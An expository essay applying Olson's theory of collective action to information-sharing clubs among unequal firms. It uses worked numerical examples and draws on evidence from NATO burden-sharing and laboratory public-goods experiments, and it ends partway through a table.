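# Unequal Members in Information-Sharing Clubs and the Burden on the Largest Firm

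## What an information club is and how its members differ in size

Competing firms sometimes tell one another about the attacks they have suffered and the flaws they have found in their own systems. Financial companies in the United States do so through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a non-profit body that collects warnings and passes them to its members. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes a similar agreement that the members signed in March 2025.

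An information club is a group of firms that share findings with one another and can exclude outsiders. A finding is one piece of knowledge about a threat, flaw, failure or dangerous capability, such as that a certain forged invoice carries malware or that a certain valve sticks in cold weather. The pool is the set of distinct findings that members have shared, so if two members report the same flaw, the pool grows by one.

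Members seldom have equal amounts to report. The member with the most findings is the leader, and any member with fewer is a smaller member. This raises the question of why the leader would share its findings with rivals that can tell it little in return.

The main difficulty with sharing a report is what rivals do with it, which can cost a company far more than sending it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a 2015 analysis for the US Congress, put the likely cost of sharing at under $100,000 for a company, including membership of a specialised organisation. But a company that explains how intruders got in, and what kept them out, may give a competitor lessons that it spent heavily to learn. A member's competitive loss is the profit it loses because its findings improve its rivals. Its learning gain is what it gains from findings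 it did not already have.

The Congressional Research Service points out that firms that make similar products with similar technology have the most to learn from each other and are also the most likely to compete. For example, a water company could tell a bank everything it knows about failing pumps without losing a customer, but the bank would have little use for the information.

### Findings as a collective good

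A finding is not used up when a firm uses it. Economists call such goods nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast a kilogram of rice, which one person's meal uses up, with a million labelled images, which any number of firms can use to train software at the same time. If machinery were nonrival, they remark, every car worker could use the whole industry's equipment at once. When one firm works out how to recognise the forged invoice, its rivals can adopt the same filter without making the first firm's filter any less effective.

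None of this obliges a firm to share. Jones and Tonetti observe that a firm can encrypt its data and keep it private, whereas ideas spread when engineers change jobs. A finding is usually part data and part idea. News that attackers came in through a supplier will spread through an industry by word of mouth, but the server logs that would let another firm spot the same attackers stay private until their owner releases them. The news alone may not be enough to protect other firms. The Congressional Research Service mentions that Home Depot was attacked through a compromised vendor, much as Target had been earlier, although the broad outline of the Target case was widely known by then.

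Findings leak in other ways too. Consultants who clean up after a breach take what they learned to their next client, and insurers who investigate claims can do the same. So a club can probably keep most, but not all, of its findings from outsiders.

The pool is a collective good for the club's members, meaning that it benefits all of them regardless of who contributed to it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) defined a collective good relative to a particular group, as one that cannot feasibly be withheld from some members of the group while others enjoy it. In his example, a parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good for someone who has to buy a seat in the stands. Club members are like the people with windows, except that their access depends on a rule the club could change. If a club gave each member only as much information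 as that member had put in, its pool would no longer be a collective good in Olson's sense.

While the rule stands, members can free-ride, which means taking a collective good while giving less than one's share towards it, or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that create the temptation:

- the benefit to each member depends mainly on what the others contribute;
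- a member's own contribution probably costs it more than it brings back;
- one member's choice has little effect on how much the others contribute.

Information clubs fit the first condition almost perfectly, since no firm learns anything new from its own report. They will often fit the condition about costs too, at least where rivals can profit from the report. It is more doubtful that one member's silence would leave the others' behavior unchanged. In a club of five, the others will notice if the best-informed firm stops reporting, and they may stop too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that where nobody contributes, there is a free-rider problem without any free riders, because nobody has produced anything to free-ride on.

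Information clubs also do not fit neatly into Olson's distinction between exclusive and inclusive collective goods. Firms that restrict output to keep a price high want as few sellers in the market as possible, because each sale one firm makes at that price is a sale another cannot make. Olson called the high price an exclusive collective good. Firms that lobby for lower taxes want others to join them, because a newcomer can share the cost and takes nothing from the rest, so lower taxes are an inclusive collective good. The same firms can form either kind of group, depending on their goal.

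A shared finding is inclusive insofar as it prevents attacks, since a rival's safer systems do not make anyone else's less safe, but exclusive insofar as it helps the rival win customers. Members would therefore probably have mixed feelings about newcomers, like the labour unions in Olson's account, which preached working-class solidarity but used apprenticeship rules to keep new workers out of particular trades.

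### Three kinds of size

The "largest" member of a club can mean the firm that holds the most findings, the one with the most to gain from the pool, or the one that sells the most in the market, and these may be different firms.

Olson defined a member's size by how much it benefits from a given amount of the collective good. He measured this stake as a fraction, F = V<sub>i</sub>/V<sub>g</sub>, where V<sub>i</sub> is the value of the good to member i and V<sub>g</sub> is its value to the whole group. In a group of property owners who want lower property taxes, the owner of vast estates saves more from any given cut than the owner of a cottage, and so has a larger stake, though each is one member. Olson used stakes, not knowledge, to derive his claim that the largest member of a small group bears a disproportionate share of the burden.

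The property owners contribute time and money, and owning more land does not reduce what an owner gains from a tax cut. Members of an information club contribute findings. To the extent that the pool's value lies in learning, a firm gains less from it the more findings it already holds, and a firm that already knows nearly everything gains almost nothing. The firm with the most findings may therefore be, in Olson's terms, the smallest member of the club.

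A firm with more customers presumably meets more attacks and sees more failures, so it has more findings. It also has a greater stake in each new finding because it has more customers to protect. But market share is only loosely tied to knowledge, since a small company that looks hard for flaws can know more than a much larger one that does not.

### A club of three firms

Invented numbers help to distinguish these. Firms A, B and C have 100 distinct findings between them. A holds 80, B holds 30 and C holds 10. The holdings add up to 120 because A has 13 findings in common with B and 7 with C, while B and C have none in common. That leaves 60 findings that only A holds, 17 that only B holds and 3 that only C holds.

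| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings held | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Findings no other member holds | 60 | 17 | 3 |
| New findings when all three pool | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Size of the pool without this firm | 40 | 83 | 97 |

If everyone reports everything, a member's learning gain, counted in findings, is the size of the pool minus what the member already held. The leader held the most, so it always learns the fewest new findings, however much the members' holdings overlap. The difference between two members' gains equals the difference between their initial holdings. For example, C learns 70 more findings than A because A started with 70 more.

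A's membership also matters much more to the others than to A. If A stays out, the pool falls to 40 findings, B learns 10 instead of 70, and C learns 30 instead of 90. B and C each lose 60 findings, while A loses 20.

Now suppose that A joins, reads everything and reports nothing. It still learns its 20. C, if it tried the same trick, would still learn its 90. Nobody's own report adds to its own learning, so if reporting costs anything at all, and if the others do not react, silence pays for every member of the club. (C is not free-riding merely because it receives 90 findings and adds 3 that nobody else had. If C has reported all ten that it holds, it has given what it had to give.)

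Calculating each firm's stake from these counts requires a further assumption about what a finding is worth. One possibility is that every new finding is worth the same to any firm that learns it. The three firms then gain 180 units in total, of which A gets 20. Although A leads in findings, it has the smallest stake, at 11%, compared with 39% for B and 50% for C.

Suppose instead that a finding's value to a firm is proportional to the number of customers the firm has to protect, and that A serves 70% of the industry's customers, B 20% and C 10%. A's 20 new findings are then worth as much to A as B's 70 are to B, since 20 × 70 and 70 × 20 both equal 1,400. C's gain is 900. The stakes are therefore 38% for A, 38% for B and 24% for C. A holds 80% of the findings, has 70% of the market and has a 38% stake, so an argument that relies on one of these figures may fail if another is used. The 38%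 covers only the gain from learning, and leaves out both competitive loss and whatever A gains when its rivals have fewer accidents.

### What the count leaves out

Findings often differ enormously in value. If one of the three findings that only C holds were worth fifty ordinary ones, A's gain from the pool would jump from 20 to 69, and C would be a much better partner than its ten findings suggest. A could hardly know this before joining. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) studied commercial threat intelligence, which is information about attackers sold by specialist companies. Their respondents judged its value mostly by informal processes and rules of thumb rather than by the measures researchers had proposed. If organisations cannot put a firm number on information sold at a high price, rivals will presumably struggle to agree on how many of C's findings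 are a fair exchange for sixty of A's.

The value of a finding also depends on who receives it. The Congressional Research Service warns that shared information may not apply to the firm that receives it, or may be hard for that firm to use. C might run different software from A, or have only two people to read what A's 200-person security department sends. In either case, 90 overstates what C gains.

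How much the leader learns also depends on how far the members' findings overlap. In the example, A already knows 13 of B's 30 findings. With no overlap at all, the same holdings of 80, 30 and 10 would make a pool of 120, and A would learn 40 findings instead of 20. Real overlaps can be far smaller than the one between A and B. *A different cup of TI?* compares two leading vendors' feeds of indicators, the technical traces by which defenders recognise an attack. For 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track, it reports an average overlap of 2.5% to 4.0%. The figure does not apply directly to clubs, because vendors are not a club and an indicator is narrower than most findings. But it suggests that a well-informed firm can overestimate how much of its rivals' knowledge it already has.

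A club can have many members and still produce few new findings. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community for sharing security information, had more than 4,000 members, but Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found in *Helping hands* that it mostly aggregated threat information from existing industry sources. A leader that already followed those sources might have learned very little from the other members.

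The table also leaves out the value of having a rival confirm what a member already believed. Suppose A suspects a flaw in a widely used component and puts the chance that the flaw is real at 50%. B then reports the same flaw. If such a report is four times as likely when the flaw is real as when it is not, A's estimate should rise to 80%. The pool has not grown and A's count of new findings is still 20, but A may now be sure enough to replace the component. Some of the 20 findings that A has in common with B or C will be worth hearing again for this reason, chiefly the ones A was least sure of. How much they are worth depends on where the rival got them. If B is only repeating a rumour that A also heard, its report should not change A's estimate.

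## Why the largest member pays most

Small groups often get collective goods without anyone forcing them to, even though every member of an information-sharing club may gain by withholding information. Olson argued that one member may want the good enough to buy some for its own use, and the others then receive it free. The buyer tends to be the member with the largest stake, or share of the group's benefit.

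### How much one member buys

Olson considered a member who decides alone and expects no reaction from the others. Call the amount of the good T, its value to the whole group V<sub>g</sub> and its total cost C. A member with stake F gets F × V<sub>g</sub> from the good and, if nobody else contributes, pays all of C. It keeps buying until the next unit would cost it as much as it would gain:

F × dV<sub>g</sub>/dT = dC/dT

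Here dV<sub>g</sub>/dT is what one more unit adds to the group's benefit, and dC/dT is what it adds to the cost. A member with a stake of one quarter therefore stops when the next unit's benefit to the group is four times its cost. More units would still benefit the group by more than they cost, but the only member prepared to pay for them would not gain from doing so.

The equation gives the amount a member would buy if it bought any. It may buy none, because the first unit of a collective good is often expensive. A group may have to set up an organisation first, and many goods can't be bought in small amounts. A member will pay the whole cost only if its own benefit exceeds that cost, so that F × V<sub>g</sub> > C, or F > C/V<sub>g</sub>. Olson called a group with at least one such member a privileged group. He expected a privileged group to get its collective good even without an agreement,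 though he allowed that its members might all hold off for a time, each wrongly believing that another would pay.

If no member would pay the whole bill alone, the result depends on whether members notice what the others do. When one member of a small organisation stops paying, costs rise noticeably for the rest, and they may stop too. The first member may or may not foresee this and keep paying. Olson called such groups intermediate and thought that theory could not predict what they would do. In a very large group, nobody notices a missing contribution, and he expected the group to do nothing without selective incentives, which are private rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes.

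### Three property owners

Suppose three people own all the property in a district. One owns an estate with 60% of the taxable value, another a farm with 30%, and the third a cottage with 10%. They want lower property taxes and can hire a lobbyist for $10,000 a week. T weeks of lobbying cost 10T thousand dollars and save the owners 100√T thousand dollars in total, so the first week saves $100,000 and each later week saves less. Each owner's tax cut is proportional to the value of their property, so their stakes, or shares of the savings, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

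After T weeks of lobbying, one more week saves the group about 50/√T, of which the estate owner gets 30/√T. Her share equals the weekly fee of 10 when T is 9, so on her own she would hire the lobbyist for nine weeks. The same calculation gives 2.25 weeks for the farmer and 0.25 weeks for the cottager.

But these amounts can't be added together, because her nine weeks lower everyone's taxes. A tenth week would cost 10 while saving the farmer about 5 and the cottager less than 2, so neither of them hires anyone.

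| | Estate owner | Farmer | Cottager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Weeks wanted if acting alone | 9 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Tax saved by nine weeks of lobbying | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| Payment to the lobbyist | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Net gain | 90 | 90 | 30 |

The estate owner pays the entire bill for 60% of the benefit. She still comes out 90 ahead, but so does the farmer, who paid nothing. (The tie is an accident of the numbers. If the farm's share were 35% and the cottage's 5%, the farmer would gain 105 and do better than she does.)

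Nine weeks is also far too few for the group. A tenth week would save the three owners about 16 in total, well above the weekly fee of 10, but the estate owner's share of that saving is slightly less than the fee. The group would do best with 25 weeks, after which another week would save the owners no more than the fee. Its net gain would then be 250 instead of 210.

Olson suggested that this reasoning might explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. He also expected a central city to pay a disproportionate share of the cost of roads that suburban commuters use.

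### Why unequal groups get more

If the three properties were equally valuable, each owner would want only about 2.8 weeks of lobbying, and the group would get no more than that in total. Inequality raises the total to nine weeks because it gives one owner more reason to act. Only an owner who received the whole benefit would buy the full 25 weeks, so an unequal group still falls short.

Inequality can also decide whether the campaign happens. Suppose it costs 50 to register and find a lobbyist, on top of the weekly fees. The estate owner would still gain 40 by going ahead alone. The farmer would lose money if he did so, because his 2.25 weeks of lobbying would bring him a net 22.5 before the set-up cost. In the district of three equal properties, each owner acting alone would gain about 28 before the set-up cost, so none of them would start, although a joint campaign could leave the group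 up to 200 better off. They would need to reach an agreement first. The estate owner would start without one, but she would bear the set-up cost and net 40, while the farmer would net 90.

Olson also argued that groups do worse as they grow, because each newcomer reduces everyone else's F. Suppose a fourth owner joins, with a property worth as much as the farm. The estate owner's stake falls from 60% to 46%, but the group's total benefit rises by 30%, so her own saving, which is the product of the two, stays the same. She still hires the lobbyist for nine weeks. The group's best amount has risen from 25 weeks to about 42, so the shortfall is larger even though nobody has less lobbying than before.

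If the legislature had instead set aside a fixed sum for tax rebates, a newcomer would take some of the estate owner's money, and she might give up on the campaign. So a group's growth discourages its largest member only if the members are dividing up something limited. Findings are nonrival, so a large firm's learning gain does not shrink when others join, though its profits may if the newcomers are competitors.

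### Why threats and bargains change little

The estate owner could threaten to cut the campaign unless the others contribute. Olson thought such a threat would rarely be credible, because the member with the larger stake loses more when it provides less. If she cuts the campaign from 9 weeks to 2.25, everyone's tax saving halves. She loses 90, the farmer 45 and the cottager 15.

However, she also saves 67.5 in fees, so her net loss is only 22.5, half of the farmer's. Olson's comparison is right about the lost benefits but leaves out the fees the large member saves. The threat is still weak, because carrying it out would hurt her and bring in nothing from the farmer, who wants no more than 2.25 weeks.

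She would have a much better threat if she could commit to paying nothing. The farmer would then hire the lobbyist for 2.25 weeks himself. That would save her 90 in taxes at no cost, the same as her net gain when she pays for everything, while his net gain would drop from 90 to 22.5. But it would be hard to make him believe her, because once he had paid for his 2.25 weeks, she would want to extend the campaign to nine, spending 67.5 to save another 90. He can work this out too, so he waits for her to pay. Her position is weaker mostly because she cannot bind herself. If she had visibly spent the year's money on something else, the farmer might well have paid.

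Olson also argued that a large member might not bother to bargain with a small one because it has little to gain. Nine weeks of lobbying are worth 30 to the cottager, so the cottager would contribute at most 30 towards a bill of 90, and negotiating takes time and money. But a good bargain makes a big difference to the cottager.

Olson was more hopeful about bargaining in later work. In *collective action*, an entry in an economics dictionary, Olson (2008) argued that two large firms with equal interests would have reason to keep negotiating until they reached the best result for both. He thought that small groups, given enough time, would normally get their collective goods by voluntary cooperation. He still expected the burden to fall disproportionately on the members with the greatest demand.

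The group would get to 25 weeks only if each member paid the same share of every additional week's cost as it receives of that week's benefit. Olson illustrated what happens otherwise with tenant farming. A tenant who pays for all the fertiliser but gives the landlord part of every extra bushel will stop adding fertiliser too early. In the district, if the estate owner paid 60% of each week's fee, the farmer 30% and the cottager 10%, all three would want 25 weeks.

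Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, point out that some members may prefer the result of everyone acting independently. They find that all members gain from the change if incomes are not too unequal or if the group has many members. The three property owners are few and very unequal. Under proportional sharing, the estate owner, the farmer and the cottager would net 150, 75 and 25, compared with 90, 90 and 30 when the estate owner pays for everything, so the farmer and the cottager would vote against it.

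The others would agree to 25 weeks if they paid no more than 60 and 20 of the 250 total. The estate owner would then have to pay at least 170, or 68% of the cost, for 60% of the benefit. She would still be better off, netting up to 130 instead of 90. She would pay more than her share because the others can refuse and still benefit from the nine weeks she would buy without them.

### Who contributes when paying makes a member poorer

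The example so far assumes that the estate owner's interest in another week of lobbying does not depend on how much she has already spent. That is reasonable when the good simply returns money, but most collective goods do not, and Olson acknowledged in a footnote that his simple case is too extreme for them. A member who has already paid a great deal has less money left and becomes more reluctant to spend it, while those who received the good free have more left and may want to add to the good. These income effects shift some of the burden off the largest member.

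Three neighbours, for example, have incomes of 70, 50 and 20 and would all like a flood bank. Each would ideally spend as much on private needs as the three together spend on the bank. The richest then contributes 30 and the second 10, which builds a bank worth 40 and leaves each of the two with 40 for private needs. The third has only 20 and contributes nothing. The richest neighbour therefore has half of the group's income but pays three quarters of the cost. That share is still disproportionate, though smaller than that of the estate owner, who paid the whole cost.

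Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) proved in *On the private provision of public goods* that, under weak assumptions, situations of this kind have exactly one Nash equilibrium, meaning one set of contributions that no member would want to change while the others' contributions stay the same. They also showed that a small redistribution of wealth among the contributors does not change the total. If the richest neighbour gives 10 to the second, their incomes become 60 each and they contribute 20 each, but the bank is still worth 40, because the first cuts her contribution by 10 and the second puts the whole gift into the bank.

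Larger redistributions change who contributes, which affects the total. In the table, the neighbours' combined income stays at 140 while its split varies.

| Incomes | Contributions | Value of the flood bank |
|---|---|---|
| 46.7, 46.7, 46.7 | 11.7, 11.7, 11.7 | 35 |
| 60, 60, 20 | 20, 20, 0 | 40 |
| 70, 50, 20 | 30, 10, 0 | 40 |
| 110, 20, 10 | 55, 0, 0 | 55 |

The best value for the group would be 70 in every row, so the neighbours always build too little. *Notes on income heterogeneity and number of contributors* proves, for a standard type of preferences, that high income inequality increases the number of free riders. The table shows the same thing, with no free riders in the first row and two in the last. Yet the bank is worth most in the last row, so the number of free riders is a poor measure of how well a group is supplied.

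The richest neighbour pays most here because all three have the same tastes. A poorer neighbour whose house stood next to the river might well contribute more. A low cost of supply can have the same effect. If the farmer in the earlier example could get lobbying through a cousin in the legislature for 3 a week instead of 10, he would buy 25 weeks, and the estate owner would pay nothing.

The leader in an information club already has its findings, so the direct cost of sharing them is small compared with what another member would spend to discover them. On direct costs alone, the leader is the obvious supplier, even if other members have more to gain from the pool.

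### Whether this is exploitation

Olson was uneasy about the moral overtones of "exploitation". He used the word because people commonly applied it to a mismatch between what members gain and what they sacrifice, and he drew no moral conclusion from it.

The estate owner does not seem to be exploited in the ordinary sense of the word. She gains 90 from the campaign. If the farm and the cottage did not exist and her tax saving were the same, she would still hire the lobbyist for nine weeks and gain 90. Her neighbours don't help her, but they take nothing away from her.

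The mismatch is still real. She paid 90 for the nine weeks, but would have paid 54 if the three had split the bill in proportion to their stakes. Whether the others owe her the difference of 36 is a question of fairness, which the theory doesn't cover. The farmer's share of that 36 would be 27. He could object that he never asked for nine weeks and would have chosen a campaign costing 22.5 for himself, and she could reply that he saved 90.

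All of this assumes that she doesn't care how well the neighbours do. If they were her competitors, and used the money they saved on taxes to undercut her prices, their free ride would hurt her and could leave her worse off than if there had been no campaign. "Exploitation" would then be a fairer word for it. She could also easily remedy the problem by no longer paying.

### When the members are rivals

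Olson applied the same rule to competing firms that hold back output to keep their price up. Suppose an industry can charge 4% more if it sells 1% less, and production costs nothing. A firm with a quarter of the market has to cut its output by 4% to reduce the industry's by 1%, so it roughly breaks even. A firm with half the market has to cut by only 2%, so it gains, while one with a tenth would give up 10% of its sales to get a 4% higher price. The large firm therefore holds back, and the small ones sell all they can at the price it supports.

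The high price is an exclusive collective good, and the tax cut is an inclusive one. The largest member carries the burden in both cases, but the others' success affects it differently. Olson observed that a member of an inclusive group who prospers may take on a larger share of the cost, whereas a firm that prospers in a market becomes a stronger rival.

He also expected much more bargaining in exclusive groups. A price agreement usually needs every firm in the industry, because a single holdout can expand its sales until it has taken the whole gain. Each firm therefore has a reason to demand a lot in return for joining. Inclusive groups can generally succeed without a few of their members, so members have less to gain from holding out. Olson thought his assumption of independent decisions would describe these groups reasonably well.

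An information club keeps working if one small firm withholds its findings. But its largest member has some of a holdout's power, because the other firms lose much of the pool if it refuses to share. In the club of firms A, B and C, the pool shrank from 100 findings to 40 without A.

When members compete, the cost of contributing includes any profit lost to rivals. Suppose three rival firms have the same stakes, benefits and costs as the property owners, but each unit the largest firm provides also costs it 10 in lost profit. The largest firm would want 2.25 units instead of 9, the same amount as the middle firm. If it lost 20 per unit, it would want only one unit, and the middle firm would have to buy the rest of its 2.25 units, assuming it lost no profit by doing so.

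The lobbying example also fits information sharing poorly for a reason unrelated to competition. The estate owner has to hire the lobbyist to get her own tax cut, and the others benefit too. But a firm that has found a flaw in its software can fix it without telling anyone. Even if the firm has a large stake in the pool as a whole, it learns nothing from the information it contributes.

Olson's argument applies much more directly to things a club must buy, such as staff, a secure system for exchanging reports, or an investigation of an attack that no member yet understands. The firm with the largest stake would gain from these even if it paid for them alone. That firm may not be the leader. If every new finding is worth the same to any firm, the largest stake in the club of three belongs to C, which has only ten findings to share. C might be willing to pay for the staff, but it cannot supply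 the 60 findings that only A holds. A would need some benefit other than learning to report those, such as payment or fewer accidents at rival firms.

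## Tests of the argument in alliances and experiments

Olson expected the member with the largest stake to pay more than its share. Military alliances are convenient for testing this because governments publish their defence spending and forces that deter a common enemy protect every ally. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, tested the prediction mainly on NATO.

They could not observe how much each ally gained from the alliance, so they used gross national product (GNP) as a proxy, assuming that, other things equal, a country with a larger national income values the common defence more. They measured each ally's burden as defence spending divided by GNP. If every ally paid in proportion to its GNP, this percentage would be the same for all.

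In 1964 the burden ranged from 9% in the United States to 1.7% in Luxembourg. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between GNP and the burden was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 that they are unrelated. This was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the correlation for 1960 was 0.64. The calculation excluded Iceland, which ranked last on both measures and would have raised the correlation. The larger allies also tended to be richer per head, but this did not explain the result.

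The disproportion in NATO was fairly mild. By Olson and Zeckhauser's figures, the United States had 60% of the members' combined GNP and accounted for 71% of their defence spending. The estate owner in the lobbying example also had a 60% stake, but she paid the whole bill. NATO looked more like the example of the three neighbours and the flood bank, where the second neighbour also contributed.

With only 14 countries, a single country can change the result considerably. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7% of its GNP on defence, a larger share than any other country except the United States. The correlation would rise to 0.73 without Portugal and fall to 0.36 without the United States, which is too low to be significant among 13 countries.

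Olson and Zeckhauser found similar patterns elsewhere. Larger members of the United Nations came closer to paying their assessed contributions in full, with a correlation of 0.40 across 97 countries. The evidence on foreign aid was weaker. Larger donors gave a higher percentage of their income, but the correlation was significant in one data set and just short of significance in another.

### When allies split each bill

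An ally that adds a division to its army normally pays the whole cost, though it gets only part of the benefit. NATO paid for its shared pipelines and supply depots differently. The members negotiated a percentage for each country, and each country paid that percentage of whatever they built. The theory predicts that the largest member should not bear a disproportionate burden under such an arrangement. Olson and Zeckhauser's data for 1960 allow a comparison:

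| | Share of combined national income | Share of military budgets | Share of infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Germany, United Kingdom and France | 23% | 18% | 36% |
| The other ten members | 14% | 8% | 28% |

The small allies paid less than their share of the military budgets but about twice their share of the infrastructure. The correlation between a country's income and the fraction of that income it spent on infrastructure was −0.54.

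This reversal is better evidence for the theory than the main result, because it comes from the same countries in the same year. If the United States had paid more for its army out of generosity, it should have been generous about pipelines as well. But the small allies had other reasons to pay for infrastructure. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the facilities stood in continental Europe, eventually became the property of the host country and earned it foreign currency. A small country could also gain prestige at little expense by paying a larger share of a small bill. The reversal still supports the theory, but some of it would probably have happened without the cost-sharing rule.

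### Benefits that one ally keeps

Portugal's colonies help explain its high spending. Olson and Zeckhauser give the example of Portugal raising troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola. Those troops might add to NATO's strength, but Portugal would want them for its own purposes even if its allies doubled their armies.

Economists call these joint products, meaning that the same spending produces both a collective and a private benefit. A country that needs a coastguard to protect its fisheries will pay for one however many ships its allies have. The more an ally's forces serve private purposes, the less it can save by relying on others, so both the shortfall in total spending and the excess burden on the largest ally should shrink.

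Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that an alliance might work better if its members trusted one another less. Allies that fear a future conflict with each other keep larger armies, which also deter the common enemy, although the allies coordinate them less well.

Private benefits also make the original test harder to interpret. Plümper and Neumayer (*Free-riding in alliances*, 2015) object that larger countries have broader military and geostrategic interests, so they would spend a larger share of their income on defence anyway. The United States, for example, would presumably have kept a fleet in the Pacific however much Belgium spent. A correlation between size and burden therefore does not establish free-riding.

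*Free-riding in alliances* makes predictions about the growth of spending rather than its level. When the largest ally expands its forces, the smaller ones become safer and have less reason to expand their own. This avoids the problem of the Pacific fleet, since a constant difference in interests doesn't affect how a small ally responds to a change. But the test is narrower, because a small ally might respond as the theory predicts and still pay its full share.

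The findings on free-riding also depend on what counts as a contribution. *An expanded investigation of alliance security free riding* adds peacekeeping, global health spending, environmental support through the United Nations and development aid to military spending, and extends the analysis to Australia, Japan and South Korea. A country that seems to be free-riding when only military spending is counted may not seem so when peacekeeping is included.

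Defence budgets don't capture everything an ally contributes. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that European allies struck a bargain with the United States during the Cold War under which they would not acquire nuclear weapons. If so, their low defence spending was partly what they received in return. Olson and Zeckhauser had already noted that an ally can bear some of its burden by making concessions on policy. Lanoszka also points out that NATO members in Central and Eastern Europe took steps to arm themselves against Russia during the Ukrainian crisis. Most of these countries are small, but they are close to the threat and so have a larger stake than their incomes suggest.

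Researchers must also choose a standard of fairness. Olson and Zeckhauser cite a thesis by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou that judged the allies' contributions by the rates at which British taxes rose with income. By that standard the United States paid about the right amount, because its people were rich, while the larger European members paid too much and the smaller ones too little.

NATO is also only one alliance, with one member far larger than the rest. Poliscidata's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* summarises a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and presents it as a challenge to the theory. According to the summary, problems with earlier tests had left little reliable evidence that small members free-ride.

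*The likelihood of local allies free-riding* (Elias, 2017) examines 144 requests for contributions that the United States made to its local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, rather than budgets. The allies were likely to free-ride 45% of the time, depending on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. An information club can exclude a member, so its leader has a threat that NATO's largest member mostly lacks. But the leader can use it only if the other members need the pool and the rules allow the club to expel them.

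### Players who gain different amounts

Laboratory researchers can set each person's stake instead of estimating it from national income. Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, put 81 people into groups of three for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute to a common project. In ordinary groups, every contributed token paid half a token to each of the three players. A selfish player would therefore contribute nothing, although the group would earn the most if everyone contributed everything.

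In privileged groups, one player received 1.5 tokens for each token contributed by anyone, while the other two still received 0.5. The high-benefit player could profit by contributing alone, which made the group privileged in Olson's sense. In half of the experiment, players could also punish each other after seeing what each had contributed. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and the target three.

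| Average per round | Each player in an ordinary group | High-benefit player | Each low-benefit player in a privileged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed, no punishment | 4.2 | 17.0 | 4.5 |
| Tokens contributed, with punishment | 15.7 | 18.4 | 9.3 |
| Earnings, no punishment | 22.1 | 42.0 | 28.5 |
| Earnings, with punishment | 23.7 | 52.4 | 24.2 |

Without punishment, privileged groups contributed twice as much in total as ordinary ones, and the high-benefit player contributed by far the most, as Olson would have expected. But that player's share of the contributions, 65%, was only slightly larger than its share of the benefits, which was 60% (1.5 of the 2.5 tokens that each contribution produced). If everyone had been selfish, the high-benefit player would have made all the contributions.

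The high-benefit players contributed less than their full 20 tokens, even though they lost half a token on each one they kept. Reuben and Riedl found that these players gave less after rounds in which the others had given little. So some people will sacrifice profit to avoid supporting free-riders, at least when the amounts are small, and Olson's theory does not allow for this.

Punishment reversed the mismatch, so that the high-benefit player supplied only half of the contributions but still received 60% of the benefit. Punishment also removed the privileged groups' advantage. Privileged groups contributed a total of 37 tokens a round, compared with 47 for ordinary groups, though the difference was not statistically significant.

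Reuben and Riedl trace the weak effect of punishment in privileged groups to both kinds of player. High-benefit players punished others without much regard to how little those players had given. Low-benefit players who had contributed nothing gave more after being punished, but the increase was only about half as large as in ordinary groups. Low-benefit players also punished the high-benefit player, especially in early rounds, apparently just for having the better position. Reuben and Riedl suggest that the players disagreed about what was fair. A large contribution from someone who profits by making it may look selfish, and the low-benefit players may have felt they owed nothing in return.

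The low-benefit players were worse off than in the version without punishment, while the high-benefit player gained about ten tokens a round. A large member that can pressure small ones may therefore benefit, but the small ones would have reason to leave if they could.

### Players with different amounts to give

The leader of an information club has more to give than the others, but may have a smaller stake. Experiments with unequal incomes are closer to this situation. Buckley and Croson (2006), in *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, used nine groups of four. In each round, two players in each group received 25 tokens and the other two received 50. Every token in the group account paid each of the four players half a token's value, and players could not punish one another.

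Rich and poor players contributed about the same number of tokens, so the poor gave a larger share of their incomes, by an estimated 11 percentage points. This is the opposite of the richest member carrying the group, but it does little to refute Olson. All four players had the same stake, and none could profit by contributing, so a selfish player would have given nothing at either income. Buckley and Croson note that Chan and colleagues (1996) used a good with diminishing returns, which is closer to the flood bank, and found that greater inequality raised total contributions, as the theory predicts.

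Buckley and Croson think their players were trying to contribute what they saw as a fair share, a quarter of the group's total. Players who had given less than a quarter tended to give more in the next round, and those who had given more tended to cut back. On average they closed a little over half of the gap. This fits the explanation, but some of it would happen anyway, since a player who gives unusually little in one round by chance will probably give more in the next.

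Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, also varied how productive each player's contributions were. They recruited 436 people online and matched them in pairs for at least 20 rounds, again without punishment. Each pair received a total of 100 tokens per round. The experimenters multiplied each player's contribution by that player's productivity and split the result equally between the two. With a productivity of 1.6, for example, a contributed token became 1.6 tokens and returned 0.8 to the contributor.

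In their model, two selfish players could keep contributing everything only if each expects to lose at least as much from the other's future withdrawal as it gains by holding back today. The last column of the table shows how likely another round must be to meet this condition in each of the five versions of the experiment.

| Tokens per round | Productivity | Payoff to each player if both give everything | Chance of another round needed |
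|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 25% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 80 | 75% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 80 | 37% |
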